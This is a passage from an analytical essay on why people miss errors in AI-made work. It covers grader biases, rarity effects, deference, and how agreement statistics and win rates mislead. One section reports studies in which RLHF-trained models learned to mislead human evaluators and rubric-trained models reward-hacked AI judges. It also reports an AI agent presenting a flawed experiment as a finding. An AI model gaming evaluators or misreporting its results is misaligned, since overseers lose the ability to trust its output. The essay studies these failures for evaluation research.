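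Missed errors in reasoning are harder to document than invented references. Russinovich and colleagues chose to audit references partly because a reference either matches a real work or doesn't, while assessing technical claims often takes expert judgement. Counts of known misses will therefore underrepresent errors in reasoning relative to errors that are easy to look up.

Deloitte's correction of the Australian report shows that an argument can remain in doubt after its facts have been fixed. The firm corrected the footnotes and bibliography and said that this did not affect the findings or recommendations. The department also said that the substance was unchanged. That could be true if the findings had other support, but if a finding depended on a false reference, removing the reference left a gap in the argument. Looking up the new references can't settle this. Someone would have to trace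 the reasoning behind each recommendation.

Authors can also acknowledge a gap without closing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a 2026 experiment in which AI agents were asked to carry out such research and write papers about it. The agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the problems that expert reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The experts still caught these problems, though a less careful reader might take the caveats as evidence that the author had dealt with them.

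### A flaw reported as a finding

GPT-6 Astra made this kind of error in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI. It set the output limit, called a token budget, too low and reported empty runs as a finding about the models it was testing. A token budget caps how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a model can use in a run.

Checking the write-up against the data would have confirmed that 22% of runs had no answer, but the explanation for that figure was wrong. If a model gets 90% of questions right when it has room to finish, but 22% of its runs stop early and count as failures, its score falls to 0.78 × 90%, or about 70%. The comparison between models could also be wrong, because models that write longer reasoning would hit the length limit more often.

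To find this flaw, a reviewer has to ask why the answers are missing, look at some of the empty runs, and repeat a few with a larger budget. If answers then appear, the supposed finding does not hold. Hong and colleagues caught the error, so their case shows which checks a reviewer would need to make, but not how often reviewers fail to make them.

The best measured example here of reviewers missing a method flaw comes from human-made work. In the second *BMJ* experiment, most of the reviewers who didn't reject the paper failed to identify its biased randomisation. Reviewers could find that flaw by reading the description of the trial. They would presumably do worse with a flaw that shows up only when someone reruns part of the work.

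### Which missed errors matter most

Many missed errors are trivial. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, according to CIDRAP, but a wrong volume number rarely misleads anyone. Even in clinical notes, where small details can matter, 56% of inventions and about 83% of omissions were not major, judging by figures from O'Kane and colleagues. A useful test is whether correcting the error would change what the reader does. By that test, the misspelt medication in Biro's experiment might not matter, but the missed ketoacidosis plainly would.

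The errors most likely to change a decision are usually flaws in the method, wrong starting figures, and omissions of something the reader needs to act safely. A method flaw or a wrong starting figure can affect every result that depends on it. An invented reference usually affects one claim, and its importance depends on what that claim supports. A made-up case could defeat a legal argument that rests on it alone.

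Invented references can also cast doubt on the rest of the work, because they show that nobody properly checked the source. One or two are weak evidence, since an author may have used an AI only to format the reference list. Ansari found no more than two in 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers. If most of a paper's references are invented, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt its other claims too.

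These errors have received a lot of attention partly because they are easy to count. One of the scans by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents per paper. No similarly cheap scan can detect when researchers stopped an experiment's runs too early or surveyed the wrong people.

A catch rate that gives every error the same weight can therefore be misleading. Suppose a sales forecast uses the wrong base year and has nine incorrect page numbers in its references. A reviewer who corrects all the page numbers but misses the base year has caught 90% of the errors, but the client still orders the wrong amount of stock.

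## Why do competent reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them, as with the biology mistake that all 12 EduPanel raters accepted. But they also miss errors they could have recognised. The physicians who let a reply describe a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug would probably have recognised the condition in an exam question. The reasons for such misses depend partly on how reviewers work. A blind grader compares deliverables without knowing who made them. A manager checking an AI's draft knows where it came from, usually has nothing to compare it with, and may have already approved dozens like it.

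### Surface quality

Clean layout and fluent prose are some evidence of quality in human work, because a person who is careful with the wording may well have been careful with the figures. They are weaker evidence in AI work, because a language model can write fluently whether or not the content is right.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects graders over three rounds. Three evaluators, all academic researchers, graded anonymised answers from four chatbots. The first round had ten questions about real events, and the evaluators scored each answer on a long list of criteria. The second had seven everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. The third had six questions meant to mislead the chatbots, some by asking about things that don't exist, and the evaluators only had to report problems.

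Across the rounds, the evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. They also mixed up the criteria, so a score for correctness might reflect how detailed the answer was. One evaluator marked down a complete answer for being too brief. When a user asked about seeing cherry blossom in Japan in mid-May, one chatbot recommended three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would usually have finished flowering. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information.

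This is weak evidence about causes. There were only three evaluators, all from the research team, and none saw the same answer in both a long and a short version. The analysts also had to decide what counted as an error. For example, they criticise the evaluators for accepting an answer in which Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter didn't exist and then listed related UNESCO work, but some readers would consider the list helpful background.

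*Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes between answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported a claim and irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost equally (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim did not significantly lower those chances. These users seem to have favoured answers with citations without checking many of them.

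On *SciArena*, a platform built by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers vote between AI answers to questions about the scientific literature in their own field. Longer answers had an advantage there too, but only about half as large as on general platforms (a coefficient of 0.141, against 0.25 to 0.33). The researchers also preferred answers whose citations supported the text.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, from 102 researchers. Length made no significant difference to which answer won once the analysis controlled for content, citations and the model that wrote the answer. If one answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. Drawing on a wider mix of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In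 a second set of only 169 comparisons, longer answers did win more often.

So the belief that graders simply reward length and references holds better for the general public than for experts. But Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and similar formatting from the answers, so their data can't show how much layout sways experts. GDPval's graders see the finished document, including its layout. It's also hard to tell a bias from a reasonable preference using votes alone, because a longer answer may contain more that the reader needs.

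A persuasive explanation could have the same effect as good formatting. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it or the model's reasoning. Those who saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% of the correct answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer. Acceptance of wrong answers rose less, from about 54% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, that smaller rise could easily be chance, so the figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

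Surface quality can influence blind grading as well as ordinary review, since removing the author's name leaves the style and layout in place.

### Time and effort

Checking work thoroughly can take nearly as long as doing it. A reviewer can often confirm a single figure in a few minutes, but it is hard to know which figure to check. Suppose the retailer's sales forecast contains 60 figures, and tracing each to its source takes four minutes. Checking them all would take four hours, perhaps as long as it took to write the forecast, and would still not reveal anything the forecast left out.

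Most reviewers check only part of the work, so they have to decide when to stop. Finding a serious error settles the matter, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the work is sound. Suppose 40% of deliverables are flawed, and an hour's checking reveals 60% of the flawed ones. If the hour reveals nothing, the chance that the deliverable is flawed has fallen from 40% to 21%:

(0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.21

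A second hour of review, if it were just as effective, would reveal a flaw in only about one case in eight (0.21 × 0.6 = 0.13). Many busy people would reasonably stop after the first hour, even though one in five of the deliverables they accept is flawed. The second hour may also be less effective than the first, because the reviewer has already made the easy checks.

The person who decides when to stop reviewing often isn't the one harmed by a missed error. A reviewer who stops early saves their own time, but a client may lose time or money months after the work is accepted. A paid grader has even less reason to keep checking, since nobody will use the deliverable.

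The argument is strong, but direct evidence for it is more limited. Bishop and McDaid found that people who looked at more spreadsheet cells corrected more errors, which fits the argument, but those people may also have been better at the job. More time doesn't guarantee success either, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper and missed about two thirds of the major errors.

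Reviewers can tire as well as run out of time. Oliveira and colleagues found systematic scoring so demanding that they cut the number of questions and replaced the detailed forms with simple error reports. They also say that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the questions and forms changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

These pressures affect almost everyone who reviews work. GDPval's graders had about an hour per comparison, enough to check some of the calculations and sources but rarely all of them. Ordinary reviewers at least know what the work is for, which can help them decide where an error would matter most.

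### Rarity

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often the target appeared. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

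A searcher who has found nothing has to decide when to give up. People learn to keep looking when targets are common, because giving up early soon leads to mistakes. When targets are rare, giving up early is nearly always right, so people gradually do it sooner. They also come to expect that nothing is there, so they need stronger evidence before they report something doubtful.

Some misses may be accidental button presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who have answered "no" many times in a row sometimes press the same button before they can stop themselves. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. A reviewer who has a day to reconsider a report would seldom make this mistake.

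Slips don't easily explain why professionals miss errors, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The second session was obviously a test, which may have made them more careful, but the gap is large.

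If this carries over to reviewing documents, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. Suppose reviewers with the same miss rates as Wolfe's volunteers checked 1,000 deliverables. If 500 were flawed, they would catch 93% of those and miss 35. If a better system produced only 10 flawed ones, they would catch 70% and miss 3. The better system is still much safer to use, but a 50-fold drop in flawed work leads to only about a 12-fold drop in flawed work that gets past review.

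A catch rate measured on one AI system may therefore be too high for its successor. Planted-error experiments could have the same problem, because researchers have to plant enough errors to measure a catch rate. Biro and colleagues put significant errors in four of 18 drafts, and physicians caught a third of them. If an AI made such errors in only one of 200 drafts, physicians who had just approved a hundred good ones might catch an even smaller share.

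Applying visual search findings to documents involves a large assumption. Wolfe's volunteers knew what the target looked like and made each decision within seconds, while someone reviewing a market report doesn't know what kind of error to look for and may spend an hour on the report. The effect is most likely in ordinary review, where someone approves a steady stream of mostly good work. Blind graders have to rank the deliverables, so they can't approve everything. But if factual errors become rare, graders may stop looking for them and decide on other grounds, such as style.

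### Deference

A reviewer may leave an error in place despite having everything they need to see it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people do this more often when they believe an AI made the error. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, with a list of which of the five answers were right and which were wrong. Each teacher also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a human colleague or an AI grader, assigned at random.

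The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four right answers and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right answer and deserved 2. Each teacher saw one version and then gave the exercise a mark of their own. Anyone who simply accepted the 5 would have been three points out. The table gives the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark:

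| Mark the teachers saw | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teacher differences such as subject, location and experience. The unadjusted averages differed by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from the AI label reducing the gap by about 0.6 points to increasing it by about 0.4.

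These errors were obvious because the teachers only had to count the right answers, so the study is better evidence about deference than about whether people can spot a mistake. It also suggests that the AI label is a fairly small part of the problem, since teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair one on average. They probably stayed close to whatever mark they had seen, but the study had no group that saw no mark, so it can't show how much of the gap this explains. Some teachers may also have thought that a wrong answer deserved partial credit. The stakes were also low, as no real student's grade depended on the answer and the reward for finishing was a €0.50 donation to charity.

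It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers regarding the AI as more competent when it was harsh. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so some may have been justifying their marking. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The researchers urge caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

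An experiment with students shows more directly that people will follow advice that conflicts with what they can see. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 169 psychology students classified 60 images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Half the students also saw an AI's suggestions, which were right for 50 images and wrong for ten. On those ten, students made an average of 2.21 errors with the AI and 0.69 without it. In further experiments, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after it stopped giving suggestions.

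Students with the AI still classified about 78% of the ten images correctly, so most didn't follow it blindly. But they made three times as many errors as students who saw only the images. Radiologists in the other experiment also did much worse when they saw wrong suggestions. Together, the two results are good evidence that a ready-made answer influences even people who can work out the right one.

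Deference to AI matters mainly in ordinary review, where people know that an AI wrote the draft. Blind graders don't see anyone else's verdict before giving their own, and they aren't told whether an AI wrote the work, although GDPval's graders could sometimes guess from the style. But the work itself contains an answer, and graders who read it before thinking about the problem may find it harder to think of a different one.

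### Training on human approval

Developers can also unintentionally make errors harder to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Answers with errors that graders notice score badly, so the model learns to make those errors less often, but it isn't penalized for errors they miss.

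If training removes more of a model's visible faults than its subtle errors, the catch rate can fall without any change in the graders. Suppose a model produces 50 deliverables with a visible fault and 50 with a subtle error, and graders catch 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. They catch 60 of the 100. Training then removes 80% of the visible faults but only 20% of the subtle errors, which leaves 10 and 40. The graders now catch 9 and 12, or 21 out of 50, so their catch rate falls from 60% to 42%. They also miss fewer flawed deliverables, 29 instead of 40.

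In this example the model only stops making the mistakes that people see. Training could also reward it for making wrong answers more convincing, which would be worse. If a confident argument for a wrong answer gets a better score than a hesitant one, the model will learn to argue confidently, and graders may then miss more errors in total.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now several generations old. For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. They all earned more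 for correct judgements. The researchers then compared how often the evaluators approved wrong output before and after the model's training:

| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
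| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 53–59% to 30–35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their output more often.

Less effort doesn't explain the change, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Before training, some of the arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators tried. The time limit must also have mattered, because the passages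 averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 15 minutes' reading, and nobody could have read a typical one carefully in three minutes.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and found that the reward models were never given the passage that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. It had little opportunity to learn to be right, so becoming more persuasive was almost the only way to improve its score.

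Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed flat in the original. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The newer model may therefore explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they didn't measure whether people would still approve more of the remaining wrong answers.

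The critics made only small checks of the programming task, which had similar but milder problems. Around a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, harder-to-read code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the post, the original researchers stand by their claim. They argue that cutting text short is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated human graders who have no time to read long sources.

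Real graders often lack time to check sources, so that defence is partly fair. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions. Its figures are best read as showing what can happen when the training score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and an even poorer one for current models. The critics still agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

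More recent work has found a related problem in rubric-based training, where an AI judge grades the answers and the model learns to satisfy as many rubric items as possible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions. Three leading AI models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

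The trained model's answers were longer, and on seven-point scales they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was true or avoided something unwanted. Using a more accurate judge during training roughly halved the loss of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which scores from a more expensive, independent judge rose and then fell while the training score kept improving.

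The judges in these newer experiments were AI models, so the results don't measure how many errors people miss. They do support the underlying mechanism, because the models being trained learned to raise their scores at the expense of qualities the scores barely measured. A developer who relied on human graders with a similar checklist could have the same problem.

Unlike deference, this cause doesn't depend on whether the reviewer knows that an AI did the work, because the errors that remain after training are the ones people tend to miss. Human professionals also learn from approval, so a consultant whose clients have never noticed a weakness in the analysis has little reason to fix it and may not know it's there.

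## Does agreement between graders show that they are right?

Benchmark designers seldom know how many errors their graders miss, so they usually report how often two graders give the same work the same verdict, which is easier to measure. This rate can be high even when both graders miss errors. Many of the things that make one grader miss an error, such as a shortage of time or a persuasive layout, also affect the other, and two graders who miss the same error will agree.

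### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both graders accept most items. Suppose two graders each accept 90 out of the same 100 deliverables at random, without reading them. They would both accept about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82%.

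Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. If the two graders above agreed on 88% of the deliverables, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

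Both measures are easy to calculate because they require only two lists of verdicts. Neither can measure accuracy, because the calculation uses no information about which deliverables are actually flawed.

### More agreement, more missed flaws

Suppose 30 out of 100 deliverables are flawed. Two graders each catch half of the flawed ones and never reject sound work. How often they agree depends on whether they miss the same flaws:

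| Which flaws the graders miss | Agreement | Kappa | Flaws that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same ones | 100% | 1.00 | 15 |
| Independent of each other | 85% | 0.41 | 7.5 on average |
| None in common | 70% | −0.18 | 0 |

In the middle row, each flaw has a one in four chance of being missed by both graders and a one in two chance of being caught by only one, so the graders disagree on 15 deliverables. They are equally good at their job in all three rows, but they both miss more flaws in the rows where they agree more. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it ranks the rows in the same order as simple agreement does.

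The last column matters only if someone follows up when either grader objects. If an employer relies on one grader, 15 flawed deliverables pass in every row.

Graders' misses are unlikely to be independent, even if the graders never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose each grader catches 90% of the 15 easiest flaws and 10% of the 15 hardest. Each still catches half of the flaws, but they now agree on about 95% of the deliverables, and both miss about 12 flaws. The errors in Anderson's spreadsheet experiment also varied widely in difficulty. All 12 EduPanel raters agreed in accepting the biology mistake in a teaching video.

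### GDPval's 71% and 66%

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement among GDPval's human experts and 66% agreement between the automated grader and the experts. A verdict scores 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the gap between two scores. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement, so these percentages can't be read as the shares of identical verdicts. The 71% could mean that the experts gave identical verdicts 71% of the time and opposite ones otherwise, or that they gave identical verdicts only 42% of the time and were half a point apart on the rest.

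Graders who tossed a coin to choose between the two deliverables would score 50% on this measure, and graders who chose at random among a win, a tie and a loss would score 56%. Against either baseline, the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The paper doesn't report kappa because the researchers consider such statistics less directly applicable to ordered scores, although weighted kappa is designed for them.

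One expert's verdict on a single comparison only weakly predicts another's. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings. The form worded this option as a disagreement with the original grader, so these experts presumably knew the first verdict, and some may have been reluctant to contradict it.

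The 71% agreement rate doesn't show how many errors the experts missed, because it doesn't separate missed errors from differences in taste, and it counts shared mistakes as agreement. Suppose two experts compare the retailer's forecast, which has the wrong base year, with a plainer but correct one. If one expert finds the error and the other prefers the flawed forecast for its charts, they disagree because the second expert missed the error. If neither checks the base year and both like the charts, they agree and are both wrong. They could also disagree about two sound forecasts purely as a matter of taste. Averaging nine comparisons per task reduces some of the random disagreement, but not the errors that graders tend to miss together.

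Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. When two graders both mark down a PDF full of black squares, their agreement is little evidence that either would notice a wrong starting figure.

The automated grader's 66% agreement with the experts has the same limits. OpenAI also trained the grader to compare work in the style of the experts, so the figure measures how well it predicts their judgments. If the grader caught the wrong base year and the experts missed it, the figure would go down.

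### Proofs that experts read differently

Experts often disagree about whether a proof is right, even though taste should matter less in mathematics, where a step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on research-level problems. The mathematician who wrote each problem graded the answers from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. To check the reliability of these grades, the researchers had several people grade the answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 27% agreement.

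The graders also recorded what kind of mistake each answer contained. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. These figures exclude cases where either grader was unsure. Two graders who decided by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Graders can often compare a final result with a known answer, but they have to search the solution for a faulty step.

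Some of these disagreements did not come from missed errors. One grader might record a mistake as faulty logic and another as a conceptual misunderstanding. In some disagreements about the overall grade, the second grader wrongly rejected a solution because they didn't know that a result it cited exists. Schmitt and colleagues expect the people who wrote the problems to make that mistake less often, which seems reasonable.

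*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, shows how easily people confuse agreement with accuracy. Its 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect and gave reasons. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They saw the official solution when there was one, didn't know which model had written the proof, and could abstain if it was too convoluted. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

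The paper then lists 90.4% as the human score in a table of AI judges' accuracy. Henkel (2025), in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, repeats it as a "human baseline" for judging proofs. But it measures how often two people agreed. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that a single judge is right about 95% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

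(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* ≈ 0.05

This is close to the lowest error rate the data allow. When two judges disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them is wrong, so 9.6% disagreement means that at least 4.8% of the verdicts were wrong. Any proof that both judges got wrong adds to that. If both had missed an error in another 5% of the proofs, the error rate would be 9.8%, and they would still have agreed 90.4% of the time.

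The judges' errors may not have been independent, because after several hundred proofs the researchers began showing them an AI-written summary of possible problems in each proof. The judges said that this helped them find errors, but two judges who read the same summary may both overlook what it left out. The researchers found that the AI's own verdicts matched the judges' no more often after the change. This is some evidence that the judges weren't copying the AI, but it doesn't show whether they missed the same errors as each other.

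These judges probably caught more errors than most reviewers do. They had official solutions to compare with, and errors were common. They marked 57% of the proofs as incorrect. If they missed flaws in another 5%, their catch rate was 57 ÷ 62, or about 92%. The judges would have to miss many of the same flawed proofs for that rate to fall to the 25% to 45% typical of people reviewing long documents or AI drafts.

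### The same pattern in students' work

Graders also miss errors in human-written proofs. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants used a shared rubric to grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. One graduate and one undergraduate assistant graded each student's work, and they agreed on 87% of the 150 marks for solution quality. The researchers examined the disagreements and found that one of the two assistants had often missed an error.

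The assistants agreed more often, 95% of the time, on the quality of the writing, which sounds more like a matter of taste. This may be because most students received the same mark for writing, which would make agreement by chance very likely. The study reports no kappa, so it's hard to tell.

Agreement can be much lower even with a shared rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers graded 171 answers from the same 57 quizzes, and their scores matched exactly only about 45% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that human grading is inherently subjective. That may be part of the explanation, but Mahinpei and colleagues show why it's worth rechecking the work before settling on it, since a missed error and a difference of opinion look the same in a table of scores.

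### What graders' disagreements are good for

Low agreement can show that graders are making mistakes. If a question has a right answer and only two possible verdicts, the share of wrong verdicts must be at least half the share of disagreements. IMProofBench's graders disagreed a third of the time about whether the logic was wrong, so at least a sixth of those verdicts were wrong, unless the graders understood the category differently, in which case the standard was unclear. High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right.

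The reasons graders give can show whether they are right when their verdicts alone can't. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three expert referees assessed each of 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems. One referee asked for minor revisions to a solution that another called essentially flawless, but both thought the mathematics was correct and differed only about the exposition. All three referees rejected another solution, and their reports gave a counterexample to a claim on which its proof depended. Other mathematicians can check the counterexample, which makes it far better evidence than the three referees' agreement.

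*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used these solutions to test automated checkers. The researchers discarded the work of one error-prone system, then kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Removing disputed proofs gives a cleaner answer key, but it doesn't catch errors that every referee missed, and it may remove the proofs that are hardest to judge.

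Many projects recheck work only where graders differ. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gave most of its university-level proofs to two experts and brought in a third if they disagreed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had graders score proofs from 0 to 7 and flagged a disagreement only if two scores were more than one point apart. In First Proof's third batch, described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a solution passed or failed on the referees' average score, which can hide a serious objection from one referee.

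Bringing in a third expert when two graders disagree is a sensible use of expensive time, because a disagreement is a good sign that somebody has missed something. But the benefit depends on how much the first two graders' misses overlap. In the example with 30 flawed deliverables, if the misses were independent, a third expert who was always right would settle all 15 disagreements, leaving an average of 7.5 flaws that both graders had missed. If the first two graders had missed the same flaws, the third expert would never be called in, and 15 flaws would go undetected.

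The overlap can also give an estimate of how many deliverables were flawed, by a method ecologists use to count wild animals. If each grader finds 15 flawed deliverables and 7.5 of them are the same, the estimated total is 15 × 15 ÷ 7.5, or 30, which is correct. But this works only if the graders' misses are independent. If both find the same 15, the estimate is 15 × 15 ÷ 15, or 15, which wrongly implies that they found every flawed deliverable. To find the other 15, someone would have to recheck work that both graders had accepted.

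## How do missed errors change a win rate?

A missed error affects a win rate only if it changes which deliverable the grader prefers. If graders misjudge AI and human work equally often, the win rate moves towards 50%. If they miss more errors in one side's work, the win rate moves in that side's favour, and that side can win more often even when its work is worse.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that one deliverable in every comparison is better, meaning that a grader who checked everything would prefer it, and that actual graders pick the better one 80% of the time, whoever made it. If the AI's deliverable is better in 30 out of 100 comparisons, the graders pick it in 24 of those 30. They also wrongly pick it in 20% of the other 70, which adds 14 wins. The AI's measured win rate is therefore 38%.

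If the AI's work were better in 70 comparisons, the same graders would give it 56 deserved wins and 6 undeserved ones, or 62%. In general, if *w* is the true win rate and *a* is the graders' accuracy,

measured win rate = *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

If graders are right 80% of the time, the measured win rate is three fifths as far from 50% as the true one. Random mistakes therefore raise the measured win rate of whichever side is behind, but they don't change which side is ahead unless graders are wrong more often than right. They also cap the measured win rate, so at 80% accuracy an AI whose work was better every time would win only 80% of comparisons.

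Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this bias. Ten thousand comparisons would give a more precise estimate than a hundred, but the estimate would still center on 38%. Taking a majority vote on each comparison can reduce the bias. Three graders who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time, which brings the measured rate down to 34%. The vote doesn't help if all three overlook the same wrong base year.

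### Unequal detection

A simple model shows how the win rate changes when one side's errors are harder to see. Let *eA* and *eH* be the shares of AI and human deliverables that have a serious error, and *dA* and *dH* the chances that a grader notices it. If the grader notices an error in only one deliverable, the other wins. If the grader notices errors in both or in neither, a coin toss decides the winner.

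If graders tossed a coin every time, the AI would win 50%. Whenever only the human's deliverable has a noticed error, the AI gets a whole win instead of half of one. Whenever only the AI's has a noticed error, it gets nothing instead of half. Comparisons with noticed errors on both sides add equally to the two totals and cancel out, which leaves

AI win rate = 1/2 + (*eH* × *dH* − *eA* × *dA*) ÷ 2

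Suppose 40% of the AI's deliverables have a serious error, against 20% of the human's:

| AI errors noticed | Human errors noticed | AI win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% |
| 30% | 80% | 52% |
| 80% | 50% | 39% |

When graders miss half of all errors, the win rate moves towards 50%, as it does when they make random mistakes. In the fourth row, the AI wins most comparisons despite making serious errors twice as often as the human. Missed errors shift the win rate by half the difference between the two sides' rates of unnoticed errors. In the third row, graders miss an error in 20% of the AI's deliverables and 4% of the human's, a 16-point difference that raises the AI's win rate by 8 points, from 40% to 48%.

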